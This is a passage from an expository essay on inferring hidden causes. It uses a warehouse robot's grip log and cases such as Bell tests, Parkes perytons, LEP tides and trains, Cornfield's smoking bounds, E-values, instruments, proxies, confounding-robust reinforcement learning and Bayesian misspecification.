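The fast causal inference (FCI) algorithm, developed by Peter Spirtes and colleagues in the 1990s, searches for hidden common causes by testing which recorded variables are related to which others. It starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes a link if the two variables are independent, either overall or among cases where certain other variables have the same values. From the remaining links, it infers which variables could cause which others. It draws a double-headed arrow between two variables when neither causes the other and a hidden factor must affect both.

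Suppose the operators' log has two more columns. One shows whether the robot's battery lamp was lit, which happens at random on one lift in ten and makes both operators use grip B. The other shows whether the box contained books or clothes. Books are harder to lift, but the operators can't see inside the boxes. The log then has the following pattern:

- the lamp is related to the grip but not to success;
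- the contents are related to success but not to the grip;
- the grip is related to success.

If grip A really worked better, success would drop from 60% to 44% whenever the lamp was lit, because the robot would be using the worse grip. Success stays at 60%, so the grip does not affect it. Success does not affect the grip either, because then the contents would be related to the grip, and they aren't. Yet the grip and success are correlated, so the algorithm connects them with a double-headed arrow, which represents an unobserved common cause, in this case the hour.

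The conclusion depends on an assumption called faithfulness, that variables are never independent merely because two effects happen to cancel. Suppose grip B really was worse, but the operators took more care whenever the lamp was lit, and this raised success by as much as grip B lowered it. The lamp would again be unrelated to success, and the algorithm would wrongly infer that the grip made no difference. Effects that nearly cancel cause the same problem when there is little data. The standard version also assumes that there are no causal loops and that the algorithm correctly identifies which variables are independent. If the log contains only the grip and the result, FCI leaves the relationship undecided, as the first limit requires.

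### Bell's theorem

In quantum physics, measurements on two distant particles can be correlated. In 1964 the physicist John Bell proved that, under certain assumptions, no hidden common cause, such as properties the particles acquired when they were together, can produce all the correlations that quantum theory predicts. The proof does not require specifying what the hidden cause is or how many parts it has.

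Hensen, Bernien and colleagues (2015), in *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins*, describe the CHSH version of Bell's inequality, named after Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt. It involves two boxes, one on the left and one on the right. On each trial, each box receives a random input, 0 or 1, and returns an output, +1 or −1.

Let U be everything that might influence the outputs except the inputs. Write x₀ and x₁ for the outputs the left box would give to inputs 0 and 1, and y₀ and y₁ for those of the right box. A value of U settles all four, and if there is any further randomness in a box, we can include that in U. This assumes that the output on one side does not depend on the input on the other. Now consider

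x₀y₀ + x₀y₁ + x₁y₀ − x₁y₁ = x₀(y₀ + y₁) + x₁(y₀ − y₁).

If y₀ and y₁ are equal, the second bracket is zero and the first is +2 or −2. If they are opposite, the first bracket is zero and the second is +2 or −2. So the whole expression is always +2 or −2, and its average over U can't be more than 2.

Each trial reveals only one of the four products, because each box receives only one input. Experimenters therefore average each product over the trials that had the right pair of inputs, and combine the four averages into a number called S. This is legitimate if U has the same distribution whichever inputs the boxes receive,

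P(u | inputs) = P(u),

which is the same step that made the robot's coin flip work. Under these assumptions S is at most 2. Quantum theory predicts that S can reach 2√2, or about 2.83.

The proof works for any hidden factor U, however complicated, because U matters only through which of 16 combinations of x₀, x₁, y₀ and y₁ it produces. A variable with eight values could stand in for every influence on the robot's grips for much the same reason.

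Experiments had violated the limit since the 1970s, but they all had loopholes. In some, a signal no faster than light could have carried one box's input to the other before the other gave its output. In others, the detectors missed many particles, and the ones they caught might not have been typical. Hensen and colleagues closed both loopholes at once in Delft. They placed two diamonds 1,280 metres apart and used an electron in each as a box. Light takes 4.27 millionths of a second to cover that distance, and each side picked its input and recorded its output within that time. A third laboratory between them signalled when the electrons were ready, and the researchers counted every trial that followed such a signal.

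They completed 245 trials in 220 hours and found S = 2.42, with a standard error of 0.20. If a hidden factor of the kind Bell considered had produced the results, the probability of a violation this large would have been at most 3.9%, even if the boxes could remember every earlier trial.

That is fairly weak evidence on its own, but within three months two other groups ran loophole-free tests with pairs of photons, and in each the corresponding probability was below one in a million. *Loophole-Free Bell Tests and the Falsification of Local Realism* (2018) reviews all three experiments.

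A hidden factor U could still be responsible if it also influenced the inputs. Suppose U determines both inputs and carries that information to both boxes. The boxes can then give equal outputs for every pair of inputs except (1, 1), and opposite outputs for that pair, which makes S equal to 4. U would be a confounder, like the hour in the operators' log, and by the first limit a confounder can imitate anything.

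Experimenters can check their inputs for obvious faults. Hensen and colleagues at Delft repeated their experiment and analysed the distribution of the inputs in *Loophole-free Bell test using electron spins in diamond* (2016). But a computer program can produce inputs that pass every ordinary test of randomness and are still completely predictable to anyone who knows the program's starting state. The Delft team concede that it is impossible to prove when and where a random input came into existence. Their data exclude only theories in which something fixed the inputs no more than 690 billionths of a second before the team recorded them. They suggest that future tests could narrow the possibilities by moving the random number generators or letting people choose the inputs.

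Most physicists accept the assumption, and there is a good argument for it. A factor that could coordinate random number generators with distant electrons could just as well determine which patients a coin flip assigns to a drug. Anyone who takes this possibility seriously has to doubt randomised trials in general. Hidden factors also remain possible if they can act faster than light, as they do in David Bohm's interpretation of quantum mechanics.

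### Perytons

Astronomers at the Parkes radio telescope in Australia had to find a cause that was missing from their model. The telescope occasionally picked up bursts of radio waves, called perytons, that lasted about a quarter of a second. They swept across frequencies almost like a pulse that has crossed the thin gas between the stars. This resemblance cast doubt on the first fast radio burst, a brief signal the telescope had recorded in 2001 that seemed to come from outside our galaxy. *Fast Radio Bursts* (2018) mentions atmospheric discharges, meteors and aircraft among the proposed explanations for perytons.

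In *Identifying the source of perytons at the Parkes radio telescope*, Petroff, Keane and colleagues (2015) describe how they found the source. They already had two clues. The receiver covers 13 patches of sky at once, and perytons appeared in all or most of them, which suggested a source nearby. The 25 perytons that astronomers had reported also all came during the working day, mostly on weekdays, and in a larger collection they were most common around lunchtime. This timing suggested that something people were doing caused them, but didn't show what it was.

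The Parkes telescope recorded frequencies around 1.4 GHz. In December 2014 the observatory installed a separate monitor with a much wider range. Three perytons appeared in one week the following January, and each time the monitor showed a strong signal between 2.3 and 2.5 GHz, a range that microwave ovens use. An identical monitor 400 km away picked up such a signal during only one of them, probably by coincidence, and a telescope in India watching the same part of the sky during the third peryton detected nothing, so the source was at Parkes.

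The monitor had also recorded several hundred such signals without a peryton, so running an oven was not enough to produce one. In February the astronomers heated mugs of water in the ovens on site and got one peryton, but somebody had been using the staff kitchen's oven for another purpose at the time. In March they tried again with the telescope pointing in directions where perytons were common, and got none. Five days later, they stopped the ovens by opening the door instead of waiting for them to finish. The kitchen oven produced three perytons, each at the exact moment the door opened.

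Opening the microwave door produces a peryton only about half the time, and only if the telescope is at an angle that leaves a clear line from the oven to the receiver. After the second test, the astronomers might reasonably have ruled the ovens out. A direct experiment can miss a cause that acts only in combination with something else, in this case someone opening the door before the oven has finished.

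Knowing the source helped explain older records. On 23 June 1998 the telescope had detected 16 perytons in seven minutes, many of them 22 seconds apart. According to its service manual, the kitchen oven cycles on and off every 22 seconds at reduced power. Petroff and colleagues could not explain how the radiation had escaped that day without someone opening the door each time, or what physical process makes the signal sweep across frequencies. But they could rule out the ovens as the cause of the 2001 burst, which arrived at 5:50 in the morning, when the visitors' centre was closed and the telescope's dish blocked the line to the kitchen.

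### Tides and trains at CERN

The Large Electron Positron collider, or LEP, was a ring 26.7 km around, in a tunnel near Geneva. To measure the mass of a particle called the Z boson, physicists at CERN needed to know the energy of LEP's beams, which was about 45,600 MeV, to within about 20 parts per million. In 1991 they began using a method based on the spins of the particles, which was precise to 0.1 MeV, according to the CERN Courier. The first measurements revealed fluctuations that nobody could explain. Wenninger (2017), in *Energy Calibration and Stray Fields at LEP*, recalls that an expert on ground motion suggested tides as the cause.

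The Moon and Sun raise and lower the ground as well as the sea. In *Effects of Terrestrial Tides on the LEP Beam Energy* (1994), Arnaudon, Assmann and colleagues calculated that this changed the circumference of the LEP ring by about a millimetre. The accelerator's radio frequency fixes the length of the particles' path, so when the ring stretches or shrinks, the particles pass off-centre through the focusing magnets, which bend them slightly more or less and change their energy. The relative change in energy is about 5,400 times the relative change in circumference. A millimetre in 26.7 km is 0.04 parts per million, so the energy should change by about 200 parts per million.

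On 11 November 1992, around full moon, the physicists kept the beam stable and followed its energy for about a day. The energy varied by up to 220 parts per million, closely following the predictions of a tide model. Combining all their measurements, they estimated how much the energy changed for a given change in gravity. Their estimate was within 5% of the value they had calculated in advance from the elasticity of the Earth's crust. That agreement is much harder to attribute to coincidence than a correlation with the Moon alone.

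Wenninger writes that by the spring of 1994 the physicists' model seemed to account for every fluctuation except a rise of 5 MeV in one experiment. They had explained the effect of the tides with only a better measurement of the beam and a table of the Moon's movements, but to explain this rise they needed instruments in a new place. They had been monitoring the field of LEP's roughly 3,300 bending magnets with probes in a single reference magnet, which carried the same current as the others but stood in a building on the surface. In 1995 they put probes in two of the magnets in the tunnel.

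In *A Study of the Magnetic Dipole Field of LEP*, Dehning, Drees and Geitz (1996) report that the new probes recorded fluctuations in the tunnel's field all day and a rise over several hours. The field was quiet from around midnight until about half past four in the morning. The reference magnet showed none of these changes. The physicists checked whether the magnets' power supply was responsible, but during one run the current varied by only 2 parts in 100,000 while the field rose by 30 parts in 100,000. When the field jumped up at one probe, it dropped at the other, and the changes at one were consistently about 1.7 times as large as those at the other.

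The quiet hours suggested human activity, as the office hours had at Parkes. Myers (2019), in *The greatest lepton collider*, recalls that everyone had a favourite theory. His was aircraft, but while testing it from a car park in the Jura mountains at two in the morning, he realised that the planes had stopped landing hours earlier. Bravin, Brun and colleagues (1997), in *The Influence of Train Leakage Currents on the LEP Dipole Field*, credit a Mr Fleury of Geneva's public utility company with identifying trains as the cause.

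Electric trains return their current to the power station through the rails, and up to a quarter of it can leak into the ground. The line from Geneva to Lyon used direct current, which spreads deep into the earth, and some of it reached LEP's metal beam pipe. It entered at one point on the ring and left at another, flowing in opposite directions around the two arcs between them. That explained why the field rose at one probe when it fell at the other. The arcs' lengths were in the ratio 5 to 3, so the shorter one carried about 1.7 times as much current.

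To confirm this, the physicists simultaneously measured the voltage on the rails at a nearby station, the voltage on the beam pipe, and the magnetic field in the tunnel. On 13 November 1995, all three jumped together as the 16:50 express left Geneva for Paris. The following July, they fed a recording of that day's current through a piece of beam pipe inside a spare magnet in the laboratory. With no train involved, the magnet's field rose and jumped in nearly the same way as the field in the tunnel had.

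## How much can be said about a factor that is never measured?

The physicists at CERN found the trains by putting probes in the tunnel. An agent that learns from old records cannot go back and add a sensor. It also cannot go back and choose the actions by coin flip, which would have made the comparison between them fair even with unmeasured factors at work. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts economists, who mostly study records of choices that people made for their own reasons, with reinforcement learning researchers, who have usually had a simulator in which they could try any action as often as they liked. The warehouse manager with the operators' log is in the economists' position, but can still work out how misleading the log could be.

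### Bounds without assumptions

Suppose the operators used each grip for half of the boxes. A's true success rate is the share of all boxes that A would lift. On half of them somebody used A, and it lifted 76%. On the other half nobody tried it. If *q* is the share of those other boxes that A would have lifted, then

P(success | do(A)) = 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × *q* = 0.38 + 0.5*q*.

The log contains no information about *q*, but *q* is a share and must lie between 0 and 1, so A's true rate lies between 38% and 88%. The same calculation for B gives 0.22 + 0.5*q*, or 22% to 72%. Both ranges contain the correct answer of 60%, and they overlap so much that the log is not enough to rank the grips. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) credits the economist Charles Manski with developing the first bounds of this kind.

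A longer log would not narrow these ranges, because they don't come from chance. Each range is as wide as the share of boxes for which the operators didn't use that grip. If they had used A for 95% of boxes, its range would be 5 points wide, but B's would be 95 points wide.

The manager mostly cares about the difference between the grips. At worst for A it is 38 − 72, or −34 points, and at best it is 88 − 22, or 66 points. These limits can also be read directly from the log:

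- the lower limit is minus the sum of A's failures and B's successes, −(12% + 22%);
- the upper limit is the sum of A's successes and B's failures, 38% + 28%.

Neither sum can be negative, so zero always lies within the range. This agrees with the earlier result that a hidden common cause can reproduce any table of actions and outcomes even if the action does nothing. The two sums together cover every box in the log, so the range is always 100 points wide. Without the log it would be 200 points wide, from −100 to 100.

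Bounds this wide can still settle some decisions. If a supplier offers a suction gripper that is known to lift 30% of the warehouse's boxes, the manager can turn it down, because A lifts at least 38%. A manager who plans for the worst also has a reason to prefer A to B, since B's worst case is only 22%. But choosing by worst case favours whichever option the operators used most. If they had tried B on only 5% of boxes and it had lifted every one, its worst case would still be a 5% success rate.

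### Assuming a limit on the hidden factor

The manager can narrow the range by assuming something about how different the two operators' boxes were. Suppose each grip's success rate on the other grip's boxes would have been within δ of its rate on its own. A's true rate is then 0.76 ± δ/2 and B's is 0.44 ± δ/2, so A's lead is

0.32 ± δ.

If δ is 10 points, A leads by 22 to 42 points, and A still leads as long as δ is below 32 points. In fact A would have lifted only 44% of B's boxes (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4), which is 32 points fewer than the 76% it lifted of its own. So a manager who assumed a limit of 10 points would be wrong and could not tell from the log.

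Sometimes the manager knows the direction of the bias but not its size. If A got the easier boxes, its true rate is at most 76%, and B's is at least 44%. This lowers the upper limit on A's lead from 66 points to 32 but leaves the lower limit at −34.

### Smoking and lung cancer

By the late 1950s, studies had found that cigarette smokers developed lung cancer about nine times as often as non-smokers. Researchers could not randomly assign people to smoke, and R. A. Fisher suggested that certain genes might make people both more inclined to smoke and more prone to lung cancer.

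In *Smoking and Lung Cancer* (1959), Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues answered the objection that an unmeasured factor might explain why smokers got lung cancer more often. They supposed that smoking was harmless and that the only cause of the difference was that more smokers produced a "hormone X". They showed that X would then have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

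To see why, suppose that a share *p* of smokers and a share *q* of non-smokers have X. Let *r* be the risk of cancer without X, and *r* + *s* the risk with it. If smoking has no effect, smokers' risk divided by non-smokers' risk is

(*r* + *ps*) / (*r* + *qs*).

If nobody without X got cancer, *r* would be zero and the ratio would equal *p*/*q*. If *r* is above zero, it adds the same amount to the top and the bottom, which brings the ratio closer to one. So a ratio of nine requires *p*/*q* to be at least nine. If one non-smoker in 20 had X, at least 45% of smokers would need to have it. If more than one non-smoker in nine had X, X could not explain the whole ratio even if every smoker had it.

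We can make this argument without identifying X, but we have to judge that no factor so closely tied to smoking exists. Cornfield and his colleagues pointed out that nobody had found one. In 2008 geneticists found variants on chromosome 15 linked to both heavier smoking and lung cancer, much as Fisher had suggested, but each copy raises the odds of lung cancer by only about 30%.

### The E-value

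Cornfield's condition concerns how closely the hidden factor is tied to the action, but the factor must also have a strong enough effect on the outcome. Suppose it is *a* times as common among A's boxes as among B's, and multiplies the chance of success by *b*. It flatters A most if all of A's boxes have it, and therefore one in *a* of B's. The apparent success ratio is then

*ab* / (*a* + *b* − 1).

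If *b* is very large, this is close to *a*, which gives Cornfield's condition again. By the same reasoning, *b* must be at least as large as the ratio to be explained.

Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding reduced this to one number in 2017, in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*. Their E-value is the smallest strength that would be enough if *a* and *b* were equal. Setting both to the same number and solving for it gives

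E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)),

where RR, the risk ratio, is the ratio observed in the records. A risk ratio of nine has an E-value of about 17.5. For the operators' log RR is 0.76/0.44, or 1.73, and the E-value is 2.85. So a hidden factor could account for A's entire lead if it were 2.85 times as common among A's boxes and made success 2.85 times as likely.

In the example, we know the hidden factor is the time of day. Nine in ten of A's boxes and one in ten of B's came in the morning, so *a* is 9. Success is twice as likely in the morning, so *b* is 2. Together they could produce a ratio of up to 18/10, or 1.8, which is enough to explain the ratio of 1.73.

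One of those two numbers is well below 2.85. A manager who knew that damp halves the success rate might compare 2 with 2.85 and wrongly conclude that damp was too weak to matter. When *b* is 2, damp is strong enough if *a* is at least 6.3. VanderWeele and Ding's formula covers such unequal pairs, and a researcher can plot all the sufficient combinations, which the single number doesn't show.

John Ioannidis and two colleagues objected in 2019 that the E-value adds no information to the risk ratio, since it can be calculated from that ratio alone. Unless the risk ratio is close to one, the E-value is roughly twice the risk ratio, minus a half. Defenders reply that the E-value is meant to convert the risk ratio into units that researchers can compare with factors they did measure. If age and income each have ratios of about 1.5 with the action and the outcome, an unknown factor with ratios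 of 17.5 would be surprising.

Critics also worry that researchers will calculate an E-value, call it large and stop thinking about what they might have missed, even though no value counts as large in every field. Several weak factors can also add up. Five independent factors whose two ratios are both 1.5 could together produce a risk ratio of 1.8, which is more than enough to explain A's lead. *a* and *b* do describe all the hidden factors taken together, but this makes them much harder to judge, because people are used to thinking about one factor at a time.

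The E-value also depends on which outcome one counts. If the manager counts dropped boxes instead of lifted ones, B's failure rate is 56/24, or 2.33 times A's, and the E-value rises to 4.1, even though the log is no more trustworthy than before. The E-value seems most useful for a very large ratio like the one for smoking, where no reasonable choice of outcome or comparison makes a hidden cause look likely. For a ratio like the robot's, it mainly shows that an ordinary hidden factor would be enough to explain the difference.

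### Instruments

The manager can do better if the records include a variable that influenced the choice of grip for reasons unrelated to the boxes. Such a variable is called an instrument. It affects the action, affects the outcome only through the action, and is independent of the hidden factors. Shao gives the example of fuel prices and airline tickets. Higher fuel prices raise ticket prices but do not affect how many people want to fly, so changes in sales that follow fuel prices show the effect of ticket prices without the influence of holidays. The economist Philip Wright, Sewall Wright's father, first published the method in 1928.

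The robot's battery lamp is an instrument, because it comes on at random and makes both operators use grip B. Take the warehouse where an engineer has made B ten points better than A, although the log puts A ahead by 22. When the lamp is off, the operators use A for half the boxes and the robot lifts 65% overall. When it is on, they always use B and the robot lifts 70%. The same mix of morning and afternoon boxes arrives in both cases, so only the choice of grip can explain the change:

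(0.65 − 0.70) / (0.5 − 0) = −0.10.

This is the right answer, and the manager did not need to know that the hour mattered. Because of the lamp, the log in effect contained a small randomised experiment.

The division assumes that the difference between the grips is the same for all boxes. Without that assumption, we can still tell from the lamp that B's true rate is 70%, because the operators used B for every box when the lamp was lit. A's rate could be anything from 38% to 88%, which is between 32 points worse than B and 18 points better. That range is half as wide as it would be without an instrument.

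The hardest condition to check is that the instrument affects the outcome only through the choice. If a low battery also weakens the motor and lowers the success rate by ten points, the robot lifts only 60% of boxes when the lamp is on, and the formula puts A ten points ahead instead of ten behind. An instrument that barely affects the choice can also magnify small errors, because the formula divides by that effect. If the lamp changed the grip on only 2% of boxes, a one-point error in the measured success rates would become a 50-point error in the result. Shao warns that real data may not meet the strong assumptions such methods need.

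### Proxy variables

A proxy is a recorded variable that the hidden factor influences. One example is whether the scanner could read a box's label, because damp makes labels harder to read. The scanner read 93% of the labels on grip A's boxes and 77% of those on B's. To correct the comparison between the grips, the manager needs to know how large a difference in the lifting rate corresponds to a one-point difference in the scanning rate. The manager can estimate this with a second proxy.

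The scan of the previous box will do, because neighbouring boxes nearly always arrive in the same conditions. Take only the lifts with grip A and sort them by whether the scanner could read the previous label:

| Previous label | Current label readable | Box lifted |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | 93.4% | 76.8% |
| Unreadable | 87.9% | 65.7% |

The previous label cannot affect the current box, so both differences must come from the conditions the boxes share. Lifting drops by 11.1 points and scanning by 5.5, so a one-point change in scanning corresponds to a change of about two points in lifting. Across the warehouse, the scanner reads 85% of labels. The rate for A's boxes is 8 points above that average, which corresponds to 16 points of lifting, so A's true rate is 76 − 16 = 60%. The rate for B's boxes is 8 points below average, so B's true rate is 44 + 16 = 60%. The manager has removed the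 whole bias without measuring damp or knowing how well the scanner reads damp labels.

This works only if both proxies vary with the hidden factor. If the scanner read damp labels as reliably as dry ones, the middle column would not change and the manager would have to divide by zero. The proxies also need enough different readings. A scanner with two results can separate dry boxes from damp ones, but in general it can't also separate damp boxes from soaked ones. With more conditions, the manager has to solve a set of equations instead of doing a single division, and the matrix linking the proxies to the hidden factor must be invertible. Finally, the two scans must be related only through the conditions. A dirty lens would break this requirement because it would spoil both scans and have nothing to do with lifting.

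Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, apply this idea to a program that learns a model of its surroundings from an expert's records and then uses the model to plan. The expert could see something that the records omit, so the program uses past and present observations as the proxies. They note that the method fails if the hidden factor takes an independent new value at every step, because earlier observations then carry no information about it.

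Their test is a simulated intensive-care unit. A patient is in one of four states, from stable to critical, and a doctor chooses among three intensities of treatment over nine hours. The doctor knows whether the patient is at high or low risk, but the records don't show it. A program that didn't correct for this missing information predicted the patient's next state well, but its errors grew quickly as it predicted further ahead. The corrected program made smaller errors from the second step onwards, but its treatment strategy scored only about 1.4% higher than the other program's, averaged over 1,000 simulated episodes.

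The correction applies only to the rewards. The program still bases its predictions of how patients change on the doctor's choices, which depended on the hidden risk. The test also seems to violate the theory's condition. Four patient states and two risk levels make eight combinations, but the program can observe only the four states, so the matrix it needs to invert isn't square.

### Planning for the worst in video games

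Unlike proxies and instruments, which need particular kinds of records, Manski's bounds work with any records. Li and colleagues built the lower bound into DQN, the learning method used to train the agent that pressed the barometer button in Ashton's experiment. Their version, Causal DQN, learns from a skilled program's play of Atari video games. The skilled program receives the whole screen, but part of it is masked for Causal DQN.

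In the table-tennis game *Pong*, the mask covers the opponent and the score. The demonstrator tends to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner. To a learner that can't see the opponent, shots to the centre look better than they are, just as grip A does in the operators' log.

Ordinary DQN estimates an action's value from the occasions when somebody took it. Causal DQN also counts the occasions when the demonstrator did something else, and assumes the worst about them. For a given visible screen, its estimate is

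P(demonstrator took this action) × (reward + value of what came next)

+ P(demonstrator took another action) × (lowest possible reward + value of the worst next screen),

with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones. For a single decision this is Manski's lower limit, 0.5 × 0.76 + 0.5 × 0 for grip A. To find the worst next screen, the program draws a sample of screens and takes the one with the lowest estimated value.

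Li and colleagues tested it on twelve games, with a million steps of training and five runs for each. They scaled the scores so that 0 is random play and 1 is the demonstrator's score.

| Learner | Average score |
|---|---|
| Causal DQN | 1.04 |
| DQN that played the masked game itself | 0.13 |
| DQN that learned from the demonstrator | 0.10 |
| The same, with memory | 0.09 |

Causal DQN beat the demonstrator in seven of the twelve games, although it saw less of the screen. In *Gopher*, a farmer protects carrots from an animal that tunnels towards them. The demonstrator followed the gopher's movements underground. Causal DQN, which couldn't see the tunnel, learned to wait near the centre and move only when the gopher dug its way out. It scored 7,327 points to the demonstrator's 5,481.

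The gap between 1.04 and 0.13 is large, but the researchers chose masks that still allowed a good strategy without the hidden part. In many of the games, the masks covered little more than the score and the remaining lives, which a player hardly needs. The researchers also report that the DQN that played for itself usually began to improve after about three million steps, so some of its poor score reflects the short training.

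Assuming the worst about actions that the demonstrator rarely took tends to make the learner imitate the demonstrator, just as it favours the grip that operators used most. A program that copied the demonstrator's most common action might therefore have done well too, but the reported comparisons don't include one. The detailed version of the algorithm also replaces some of the demonstrator's actions with random ones. Those steps are a randomised experiment, so the training data include more than the demonstrator's own choices.

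The bound assumes that the hidden factor is drawn afresh at every step. In *Pong*, the hidden factor is the opponent's paddle, which stays close to where it was a moment ago, so the guarantee doesn't strictly apply. The proxy method, by contrast, requires the hidden factor to persist.

With a stronger demonstrator, Causal DQN's average score was 0.55, still far ahead of the other learners, which scored about zero. It failed completely in *Boxing* because this demonstrator fought in the right half of the ring, which the mask covered. A worst-case bound can't help a learner that never sees the useful part of the demonstration. When the researchers masked the left half instead, Causal DQN reached the maximum score of 100.

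### Using the upper bound as a hint

A learner that can also practise for itself has a use for the upper bound. Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, use it to guide the practice of simulated robots. Reward shaping gives a learner small extra rewards for reaching promising situations. If each situation *s* has a score φ(*s*), then moving from *s* to *s′* earns an extra

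γφ(*s′*) − φ(*s*),

where γ is the discount on later rewards. The learner gains by moving to a higher-scoring situation and pays when it moves back, so it can't profit by going round in circles. In theory the strategy that was best without these extra rewards is still the best with them. A bad score can slow the learner down, but it doesn't change what the learner is trying to find.

The ideal score for a situation would be the most an agent could earn from there. Records with a hidden factor don't determine this score, but they give an upper bound if one assumes the best outcome for every action the earlier agent did not take. For the two grips, the upper bounds would be 88% and 72%.

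Juliani and colleagues made 18 versions of six simulated control tasks by hiding some of the sensor readings from the learner. The agents that produced the records had all the sensors. In one task, a one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling. When the learner could not sense the angle of the robot's thigh joint, SAC, a standard method, averaged 1,450 points without shaping and 2,762 with it. The results varied widely from run to run.

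Across all 18 versions, shaping raised the average score to 1.29 times that of plain SAC. The median was only 1.09, and in many versions the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. Two other kinds of shaping, which ignored hidden factors, averaged 0.85 and 0.96. When the researchers hid all four of the hopping robot's angles, shaping gave no benefit.

A version of SAC with memory averaged 1.93, well above the shaped learner, but its median was 0.89. It did best on a few tasks. When a running robot could not sense its forward speed, the learner with memory scored 7,939 points, against 1,103 with shaping and 896 for plain SAC. A learner can estimate speed by comparing successive positions, so one with memory could infer this hidden factor. On a four-legged robot and a two-legged walker, the learner with memory did much worse than plain SAC.

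The scores that guided the learner were not true upper bounds. A robot's joints can move in infinitely many ways, so the program can't check every action and every next situation to find the best. Juliani and colleagues replaced this search with averages and samples, which can give scores that are too low. They also tried four sizes for the extra rewards and chose the one that worked best in each task. An agent can make that choice only if it can practise and compare the results, which the manager with the old log cannot do.

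## Can an agent give a probability to causes it has not thought of?

A manager who calculates bounds on a hidden factor already suspects that there might be one. The fixed-rate robot gives that possibility no probability because all of its hypotheses assume that only the grip matters, so more data makes it more confident in a wrong hypothesis.

### Certain and wrong

Suppose the robot starts by treating every possible success rate for grip A as equally likely, then learns from 1,000 of A's lifts in the operators' log, 760 of them successful. Its belief is then centred on 76%, with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so it is 95% sure that the rate lies between 73% and 79%. The true rates are still 80% in the morning and 40% in the afternoon, and their average of 60% is about 12 standard deviations from the robot's estimate.

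Bayes' rule raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted the results best and lowers the others, but the total is always 100%. If every hypothesis is wrong, the least wrong one still gains. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions an agent's belief ends up confined to a particular set of its hypotheses. These are the ones closest to the truth, as measured by the average value of

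ln (true probability of the result / probability under the hypothesis).

This average is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For grip A in the log, it is smallest at a rate of 76% and 0.057 higher at 60%. After *n* lifts, the odds of 76% over 60% are about e^(0.057*n*) to one, or more than 10²⁴ to one after 1,000 lifts. In *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved that belief also concentrates around the closest hypotheses in much larger classes, and worked out how fast.

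Berk showed that when two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, an agent's belief may never settle. For example, an agent might toss a fair coin but consider only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 25% of the time or 75% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 75% by three, and each tail divides them by three. After 100 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails will typically differ by about ten, which makes the odds about 59,000 to one for one hypothesis or the other. As the tosses continue, the favoured hypothesis keeps changing forever, and the agent spends most of its time nearly certain of a false hypothesis.

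Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, conclude that for such an agent the truth must be "already partially believed before it can become known". The agent also cannot detect the problem by updating. Bayesian belief provably converges on the truth if the truth is among the hypotheses, and the agent is certain that it is.

Gelman and Shalizi conclude that somebody has to check the model from outside. A statistician can simulate data from the fitted model and compare them with the real data. If the robot's manager did this, the simulated mornings and afternoons would have about the same success rate, unlike the real ones. This check can show that all the agent's hypotheses are wrong, which Bayes' rule never can, and it doesn't require an alternative hypothesis. Gelman and Shalizi compare this to physics around 1900, when physicists knew that something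 was wrong with Newton's theory but had no replacement.

They give an example from their research on American voters. Their first model assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every state. Graphs showed that the model did not fit the survey data, so they let the effect vary by state and found a much wider gap between rich and poor voters in Mississippi than in Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true.

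Gelman and Shalizi say that however many models they think of, there are always others that had not occurred to them. This is their reply to a committed Bayesian who might say that the richer model should have been among the hypotheses from the start. Demski and Garrabrant discuss an ambitious attempt to include every possibility, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, which gives some probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate. But no computer can run AIXI, and the proofs that it chooses good actions assume that the true environment is one of those it considers.

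Somebody must still choose what to compare, as when searching for patterns in the robot's errors. A manager who checked only the total number of successes would find nothing wrong.

### The catch-all hypothesis

An agent can reserve some probability for causes it has not thought of. The philosopher Abner Shimony proposed in 1970 that scientists should divide their belief among the seriously proposed hypotheses and a catch-all, which is that none of these is true. When somebody proposes a new hypothesis, it moves from the catch-all to the list of proposed hypotheses. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a doctor's catch-all might be "some unknown disease" before a new disease is discovered and "some other unknown disease" afterwards.

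To update the catch-all, an agent needs to know how probable the evidence would be if the catch-all were true. For an ordinary hypothesis, such as a fixed success rate of 60%, one can calculate this. For the catch-all it is an average over all the hypotheses H that nobody has listed,

P(evidence | catch-all) = Σ P(H | catch-all) × P(evidence | H),

and nobody can work out this sum without knowing what the hypotheses are.

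Suppose the robot is 99% sure that grip A lifts 60% of boxes, and puts the other 1% on the catch-all. It then drops ten boxes in a row. At a 60% success rate, the chance of this is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500. What the robot should now believe depends on the likelihood it chooses for the catch-all:

| Chance of ten drops if the catch-all is true | Probability of the catch-all afterwards |
|---|---|
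| 1 (something stops every lift) | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,024 (all sequences equally likely) | 9% |
| 1 in 9,500 (the same as for the 60% rate) | 1% |

Every row uses the same prior belief and the same evidence. An unlisted cause could make ten drops certain, as a jammed gripper would, or it could make drops rarer.

The statistician George Barnard raised this problem with L. J. Savage, a leading Bayesian, in a discussion published in 1962 and excerpted in *The "catch-all" factor* (2015). Probabilities must add up to one over all possible hypotheses, and Barnard thought nobody could list them all. He preferred to compare hypotheses by their likelihoods, which don't have to add up to a fixed total. The robot can calculate that ten drops are about 58 times as probable at a 40% success rate as at 60%, without considering what else might be true. Savage answered that one can always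 complete the list with "something else", but conceded that the probability of the data given "something else" would be particularly vague.

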